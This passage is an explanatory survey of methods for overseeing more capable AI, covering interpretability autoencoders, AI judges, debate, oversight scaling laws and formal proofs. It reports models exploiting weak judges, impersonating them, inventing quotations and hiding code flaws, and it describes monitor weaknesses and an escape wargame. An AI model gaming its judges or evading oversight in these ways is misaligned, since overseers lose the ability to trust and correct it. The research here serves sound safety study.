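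People also may not understand the 60–80% that the text recovers. A text can score well on reconstruction without being readable or describing what the activation means. The text stays readable because both copies are first trained on summaries that Claude wrote, and because training penalises the first copy for straying too far from that style. Šekrst and Geld argue that a text may identify an activation without explaining it, just as a telephone number identifies a person without describing them.

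Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have some evidence that the texts do more than that. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to write the second line of a rhyme, the text for its activation mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" (along with related words), converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. The model changed its rhyme as intended about half the time. The texts can also be wrong. One quoted a line about a white jacket that wasn't in the prompt.

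The method has helped auditors as well. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a Claude model that researchers had trained to have a hidden motive behind dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. Auditors who used the method found the motive only 12–15% of the time, without seeing the training data that had caused it. Auditors without the method succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

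In 26% of cases on a standard set of programming problems, the texts suggested that Claude knew it was being tested, compared with under 1% of real conversations. Šekrst and Geld agree that some internal state differs between tests and real conversations. They doubt that this shows a belief about being tested, because a state that only responded to artificial-looking prompts would produce the same results.

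In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested whether these autoencoders could reveal knowledge that a model has but doesn't report. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge writers' ages and native languages and the periods in which books were written. The model usually did better when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the original text. The descriptions revealed information of a kind familiar to people, which the model could not or would not state when asked.

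After the first 100 rounds of training, the reconstructions kept improving, but the descriptions became less informative about a book's period and about the methods the model might be using to solve mathematics problems. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that training may replace information useful to an auditor with information more useful for reconstruction.

### Searching without a name

Researchers can test an explanation by changing the network directly. Šekrst and Geld describe an experiment by Jack Lindsey and colleagues, who asked a Claude model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A pattern they associated with Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When they replaced that pattern with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If their explanation had been wrong, the replacement would probably not have had this effect. However, the experiment took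 a lot of human effort for a single question, and the researchers knew what to expect only because they already had the concepts of Texas and California.

Pierucci and colleagues propose using similar interventions to search for xeno-representations before trying to work out what they mean. Researchers would first look for a pattern that recurs across many prompts and data sets. They would then strengthen or remove it and see whether the model's behaviour changed in a consistent way. The change could be as odd as making the first and fifteenth words of an answer more likely to contain the letter "a". To rule out general disruption, they would compare the effect with that of random changes of the same size, then confirm it on new data using a procedure fixed in advance. A pattern would be a candidate if it passed these tests but attempts to describe its meaning kept giving weak or conflicting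 answers.

These experiments could show that an unnamed pattern matters, but they would have trouble showing that people can't understand it, because a blend of three familiar concepts might also recur, affect behaviour and attract conflicting names. To rule this out, researchers would have to try hard to break the pattern into familiar parts, and they might fail only because their tools were not good enough. Pierucci and colleagues offer hypothetical examples but no confirmed case.

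An overseer could still use a pattern that nobody understands. Suppose researchers find that strengthening one such pattern makes an AI agent delete its activity records more often. A monitor could then raise an alarm whenever the pattern became unusually active. But the researchers would have found the connection only because they already recognised deleted records as a problem. Without knowing what the pattern stood for, they couldn't predict what else the agent might do when the pattern was active.

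## Can a less able overseer check a more able AI?

An overseer who can't understand how an AI system reached a result may still be able to check the result. Finding the prime factors of 8,051 by trying primes in order takes 23 divisions, but anyone told that they are 83 and 97 can confirm it with one multiplication. No publicly known method lets an ordinary computer factor numbers hundreds of digits long in a feasible time, yet checking proposed factors takes a fraction of a second. Many hopes for overseeing very able AI depend on results being easier to check than to find.

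Checking an answer is much easier than finding it when the answer comes with its own evidence, as a completed sudoku does. The difference is much smaller for claims that something doesn't exist. One example proves that a program has a security flaw, but proving that it has none means ruling out every possible flaw. Checking whether a ten-year plan works may take ten years. Someone checking that a suggested chess move is the best available has to play about as well as whoever suggested it.

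Checkers also tend to miss faults in work they couldn't do themselves. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), a paper on frontier science benchmarks, describes AI judges that looked for solutions that reached the correct answer by a shortcut instead of the reasoning being tested. The judges overlooked shortcuts in problems beyond their own ability, so most of their remaining errors were missed shortcuts rather than false alarms.

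### Ratings by people and AI judges

The most common method is to have people rate a model's answers, then train the model to produce more of what they liked. Gaube and colleagues point out that catching errors depends on whether they are detectable and whether the overseer can identify them. Training doesn't discourage faults that raters can't see, and it encourages those that make an answer more convincing.

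Developers increasingly use AI judges instead of people, and this lets researchers measure how models learn to exploit a judge's mistakes during training. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small language models on school mathematics and rewarded them for solutions a judge accepted. The judge saw the problem and the model's solution, but not the correct answer. With one judge, the share of the smaller model's answers that it accepted rose from 57% to 91% over 150 training steps, while the share that was correct fell from 33% to 25%. With the weakest judge, acceptance reached 100% and accuracy fell to 2%.

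In nearly all of these tests, the judge was at least as large as the model it judged. Even a judge with 7 billion weights accepted a fluent solution that added 5 + 8 + 28 and got 31. So an overseer can be more able than the AI and still reward it for mistakes.

Wang also asked whether a judge's lead over the model determines how soon training starts to exploit the judge. In two comparisons planned in advance, the judge with the larger lead was fooled sooner, in one case 3.5 times sooner. How badly judges were fooled in the end depended more on how well they could tell right answers from wrong ones at the start (a correlation of −0.69). With only 12 combinations of judge and model, Wang could not formally separate the two explanations. But if the pattern holds, an overseer's general ability relative to the AI matters less than her ability at the specific checking task.

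### Training on a weaker model's labels

In 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI asked whether a strong model could learn from a weak teacher and end up better than the teacher. They had a weak model label examples, trained a much stronger one on those labels, and calculated

share of gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score)/(ceiling − teacher's score),

where the ceiling is what the strong model scores after training on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the student scores 80%, the student has recovered two-thirds of the gap. The students recovered a substantial part of the gap on standard language tasks, but only a little when they had to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer.

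A student can outdo its teacher because it already knows a great deal from reading text, and it mostly uses the labels to learn which of its abilities to apply. But this works only if the truth is easier to learn than the teacher's mistakes. Suppose a teacher labels answers as correct or incorrect and gets 20% of the labels wrong. If the mistakes are random, the student can't predict them, so it does best by judging correctly, which matches 80% of the labels. If the teacher instead marks every long answer correct and every short one incorrect, the student can match 100% of the labels by doing the same. A very able student would probably notice this habit, so greater ability could make the problem worse.

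In a more recent version of this experiment, the weak model judges the student's work throughout training instead of labelling examples beforehand. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google model on competition mathematics, with a smaller model as the judge. The student surpassed the judge, solving 72.6% of the test problems compared with the judge's 66.7%, but it would have reached 77.3% if trained on the correct answers.

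Then its accuracy fell, because it had found ways to win over the judge. By 30% of the way through training, it was impersonating the judge or another participant in about 90% of its answers. The judge's explanations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 as it checked less and less. A developer who had the correct answers could have stopped training when accuracy peaked, but this kind of training is most useful when nobody has them.

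### How debate is supposed to work

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed giving the overseer help from an AI as able as the one she is checking. In their method, called debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a less able judge picks the winner. Training rewards each system for winning, so each has an incentive to expose the other's mistakes.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a large change to a piece of software. The system that wrote the change defends it, and its opponent claims that one function gives a wrong value for a certain input. The system traces through the function, and the opponent disputes one step, which uses a software library. The system cites the library's documentation, and the opponent replies that the company runs a different version. The judge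 can settle the whole dispute by looking up the version number.

Debate can greatly reduce how much a judge has to check. Suppose a claim rests on a calculation with a million steps, one of which is wrong. The claim's defender states the result at the halfway point, and the opponent chooses the half that contains the error. They repeat this with the chosen half. After 20 rounds one step remains, because 2²⁰ is just over a million, and the judge checks only that step.

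Irving and colleagues expressed the advantage in terms of complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory they require. A judge with limited time and one untrusted adviser can settle problems in a class called NP, where every "yes" answer has a proof short enough to check. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle problems in PSPACE, the class that a computer can solve with a feasible amount of memory, however long it takes. Most theorists believe PSPACE is much larger than NP. It includes finding who wins certain board games on very large boards. A full analysis would cover an enormous number of possible games, but two perfect players can settle the question by playing one.

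This theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge is always right about the last step. Real debaters may know that an argument is wrong without being able to find the mistake.

### Flaws that nobody can find

In 2020 Beth Barnes described this as the problem of obfuscated arguments, after it had come up in practice debates. Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain it with a huge number that is the product of two secret primes. A dishonest debater claims that the number is prime, divides the smaller numbers into ten ranges, and says that none contains a factor. The honest debater can run a quick test that proves a factor exists, but the test doesn't show which range it is in. The honest debater therefore has to pick a range blindly, and will probably pick one where the dishonest debater is telling the truth.

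Brown-Cohen and colleagues solve this by letting the opponent be uncertain. One system, the prover, breaks its argument into smaller claims. Its opponent, the estimator, gives a probability that each claim is true. The prover then picks a claim and marks its probability as too high or too low. The two systems repeat this process on the chosen claim, and a person judges the final one. The prover earns points in proportion to the estimator's error, but only if it gets the direction right.

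Suppose one of ten claims is false and neither system can identify it. The estimator gives each claim a 90% chance of being true. Whichever claim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimator is off by only a tenth. If the same thing happens in the next round, it is off by about a hundredth. The prover therefore gains almost nothing by hiding the flaw.

An honest prover can still lose if its argument is too sensitive to errors in its smaller claims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument ρ-stable if the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε probability of being wrong whenever each smaller claim has at most an ε probability of being wrong. If two-thirds of studies find a drug effective, overturning the conclusion that most do would require discrediting a quarter of the favourable studies, so ρ is 4. If a conclusion needs all ten of its claims to be true, ρ is 10.

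With d levels of breakdown, an honest prover with a stable argument can guarantee itself an average of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ points, where the final round is worth up to one point. With five levels, this is about 1 in 4,000 if ρ is 4 and one in a million if ρ is 10. The method can therefore reject a correct argument if every version the prover can find is unstable. This is safer than accepting a wrong argument, but it would frustrate anyone who needed the answer.

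The estimator needs only somewhat more computing power than the prover if each round has few claims. The theoretical limit on the computing power it needs grows about eightfold with each extra claim. The July 2026 revision corrects an error in the main theorem.

Even this form of debate has to end with something a person can judge. Suppose two AI systems disagree about whether a photograph of a retina came from a man. One might point to a faint combination of features that the judge can't perceive, and breaking the claim into smaller parts might not help. The judge would then have to consult the patient's records or trust another instrument.

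### Does debate help in practice?

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate on unfamiliar scientific topics, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). The researchers chose judges so that about half started with a false general belief about the topic. The judges picked one of two statements, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, then chose again. For comparison, other judges talked to a single adviser who argued for one of the statements, which might be the false one. These are some of the results for judges the researchers did not assign beliefs to.

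| Judge | Method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 41% | 58% |
| People | Single adviser | 51% | 49% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 85% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Single adviser | 84% | 77% |
| Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model | Debate | 72% | 48% |

The improvement for people is encouraging, but individual judges were still often wrong after a debate. They did better when they voted in groups, with 65% accuracy when votes were weighted by confidence, compared with 50% for guessing. Judges who reported at least 85% confidence after a debate were also more reliable. Of these, 75% were right, but only about a quarter of all judges were that confident.

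The results for AI judges were mixed, and the fall for Claude Sonnet 4 after debate could be due to chance. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers a likely explanation for such mixed results. In its tests on programming and logic puzzles, one model proposed an answer and a critic agreed or disagreed. The critic helped in three of five pairings of a strong model with a weaker judge, reducing how often judges endorsed wrong answers by 7 to 10 percentage points. In those pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections instead of checking them.

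The judge's overall ability did not predict which pairings would benefit. That fits Wang's finding that skill at the checking task matters more than a general lead, although five pairings are very few. A single critique gave nearly all of the benefit, so the long exchanges that are central to the theory added little here.

Training with debate seems to help as well. When Kenton and colleagues added a critic to their mathematics experiment, the student's accuracy peaked at 74.7% instead of 72.6% and then stayed close to that level. But the critic learned to manipulate the judge too. In early trials it won almost every time by writing very long critiques, so they limited it to 150 words. With a weaker judge, it invented quotations and falsely accused the student of misreading the question. Letting the student reply made up for much of the judge's weakness.

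Debate therefore needs a judge who is persuaded more by evidence than by bluffing. Kenton and colleagues also warn that their judge and student were similar models, whereas people overseeing superhuman AI might fail in quite different ways.

### Overseers and AI on one scale

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to calculate how the chance of successful oversight depends on the gap in ability. They used Elo ratings, which come from chess. If an overseer has a rating of E₁ and the AI system has a rating of E₂, the overseer's chance of winning is

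1/(1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400)).

Equal ratings give a chance of one half, while an overseer who is 400 points behind wins one time in 11, or about 9%.

Language models played four games against each other. In Mafia, villagers try to identify a secret killer. In Debate, a judge tries to pick the true side. In Backdoor Code, one model hides a flaw in a program and another looks for it. In Wargames, one model plays an AI trying to escape from a company and another plays the monitor trying to stop it. Each model received separate ratings for overseeing and for evading oversight.

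Engels and colleagues then related these ratings to a measure of general ability based on people's votes for the better of two chatbot answers. They assume that as general ability rises, skill at a game stays flat until a model is able enough to play, then rises in a straight line, then flattens once there is nothing left to learn. When the AI was 400 points above its overseer in general ability, the estimated chance of successful oversight was 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames. The Debate figure is close to chance, since a judge who guessed would be right 50% of the time.

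These estimates allow for a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Every check has to succeed, so their chances multiply. If the AI is 800 points ahead of the first overseer but the game gives overseers a 400-point advantage, a single check leaves the overseer 400 points behind, with a 9% chance of success. With two evenly spaced checks, each has a 50% chance, and the chance that both succeed is 25%. With four, each has a 76% chance, and the overall chance is 33%. If the game gave overseers no advantage, adding checks would only reduce the chance of success.

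The numbers come from simple games, with models that researchers had told to deceive, so they are poor forecasts for real systems. The calculation is still useful because it makes explicit the assumption that two systems with the same general ability will be equally good at evading oversight.

### When ability is several numbers

The uneven abilities that Bengio and colleagues describe suggest that one general rating can hide the gap that matters most. Here is a hypothetical overseer who is ahead of an AI system on average and in four of five fields.

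| Field | Overseer's rating | AI's rating | Overseer's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing the company | 1800 | 1400 | 91% |
| Judging people's motives | 1800 | 1400 | 91% |
| Long-term planning | 1700 | 1500 | 76% |
| Explaining decisions | 1700 | 1500 | 76% |
| Hiding or finding flaws in code | 1200 | 1800 | 3% |
| Average rating | 1640 | 1520 | 67% |

If every field came up equally often, the overseer would win about 67% of contests, as the average ratings predict. But an AI system that wanted to evade her would not choose its field at random. If it hid a flaw in code, she would catch it 3% of the time. A tester who relied on the 67% figure might reasonably overestimate how well the overseer could manage the system.

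Improving the overseer's strengths would raise her average but wouldn't help with the code. A chain of overseers would help only if each were better than the last at finding flaws in code, and general ability might not guarantee that. She could instead hire a specialist, keep the AI away from code, or use a tool that doesn't depend on her skill. All three require her to know which field she is weak in. If the AI has an ability that no person has, that field may be missing from her table.

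### Proofs that a computer can check

An overseer can check some claims regardless of how her abilities compare with the AI's. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program has a certain property, in a form that a small checking program can confirm step by step. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. The check works the same way whether the proof comes from an honest model, a deceptive one or a mind unlike any person's.

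Until recently, formally verifying even a modest program took experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs cover the compiled code that a processor runs. According to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026), the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software by feeding it huge numbers of generated inputs.

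Such tests can cover only a tiny fraction of possible inputs, since even an input of 100 bytes can take about 10²⁴¹ values. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, explains that the team turned the existing tests into exact statements of what the code must do. Claude then proved that the programs would not crash on any input of up to 64 megabytes. It also found hundreds of bugs that the tests had missed. The proofs are about 180 million lines long, and a person reading one line per second, day and night, would need nearly six years to finish them. People don't have to read them, because the checker verifies them automatically.

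Somebody has to decide what to prove. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) stress in *The proof is in the spec* that a proof covers only its own model of the program and its own specification, the statement of what the program should do. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it. A program can also be free of memory errors and still send its users' passwords to a stranger.

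Tolmach and Klaus argue that as proofs become easier to produce, choosing the right specification becomes the bottleneck. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about formal verification but gains little confidence from hearing that a system has been verified, because verified systems can still have bugs. An AI could also write the specification, but a person would then have to notice what it left out, which is easier than reading the proof but can still be difficult.

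A proof's model of the machine can also leave something out. Attackers have extracted secret keys by measuring how long a computer takes to respond, and a proof about a program's output doesn't cover response time. If an AI system could exploit a physical effect nobody had thought of, the proof wouldn't cover that either. Many things overseers care about, such as whether advice is honest, have no exact statement to prove.

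### Does accountability require comparable minds?

When nobody can write an exact specification, societies usually rely on institutions to hold experts to account. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that these institutions depend on a rough similarity between the minds of those who govern and those who are governed. He calls this assumption cognitive comparability and argues that nobody has needed to state it.

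Legislators understand less about interest rates than central bankers do, but they can still hold a central bank accountable. With help from economists, they can see whether inflation is on target. They can also question the bank's leaders, and if the bank explains itself badly, they can still replace them. Rost expects these checks to fail together for an AI far more able than its overseers, because all of them depend on people being able to judge its performance.

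Rost discusses the objection that he built in his conclusion by taking his standards from democratic theory. He replies that the same standards give mixed results for existing institutions, with central banks doing fairly well and a secret algorithm used in criminal sentencing doing worse. That is a fair answer to the objection, but it is less helpful for deciding whether comparable minds are necessary, because none of his existing cases involves a mind far beyond a person's.

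Another objection is that people can judge an AI by its results, as a patient can tell that a treatment worked without understanding the surgeon's reasoning. Rost accepts this when the gap in ability is moderate. He argues that if the gap is very large, the AI could shape the measures people use to judge it, and might be the only one able to tell whether those measures still captured what people wanted.

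Computer-checked proofs are a clearer counterexample. A proof checker has no mind comparable to anyone's, yet it can check any prover's work against an exact standard. Rost's argument is therefore strongest where people can't state the standard exactly or observe the result independently. Such cases still include most political decisions and much ordinary advice.

Rost's main case is also more extreme than today's AI. He imagines a single system that has legal authority and is far more able than people across a broad range of subjects. A system with uneven abilities might be easy to hold to account in one field and nearly impossible to hold to account in another. He distinguishes hidden reasoning, which better tools might reveal, from reasoning that people couldn't follow even with full access. Only the second kind would make his problem permanent.

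The main methods of oversight make different assumptions about the AI, so different kinds of gap defeat them.

| Method | Assumption about the AI | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | If it fails an easier task, it lacks the harder ability | Uneven abilities, or an unexpected way to do the task |
| Reading the chain of thought | It has to write down any complicated plan | Enough ability to plan without writing |
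| Review by several models | Their mistakes are mostly independent | Shared blind spots |
| Ratings by people or AI judges | Its faults are visible to the rater | Convincing mistakes, which training then rewards |
| Training on a weaker model's labels | It learns the truth more easily than the teacher's mistakes | Simple, systematic mistakes in the labels |
| Debate | An equally able opponent can expose its errors in terms the judge can assess | Flaws nobody can find, evidence the judge can't perceive, or successful bluffing |
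| A chain of stronger and stronger overseers | Its skill at evading oversight matches its general ability | One skill far ahead of the rest |
| Computer-checked proof | None about its mind, but its task must have an exact specification | A missing requirement, or a physical effect outside the model |
| Legal and political accountability | People can judge how well it performs | A gap so wide that all the checks fail together |
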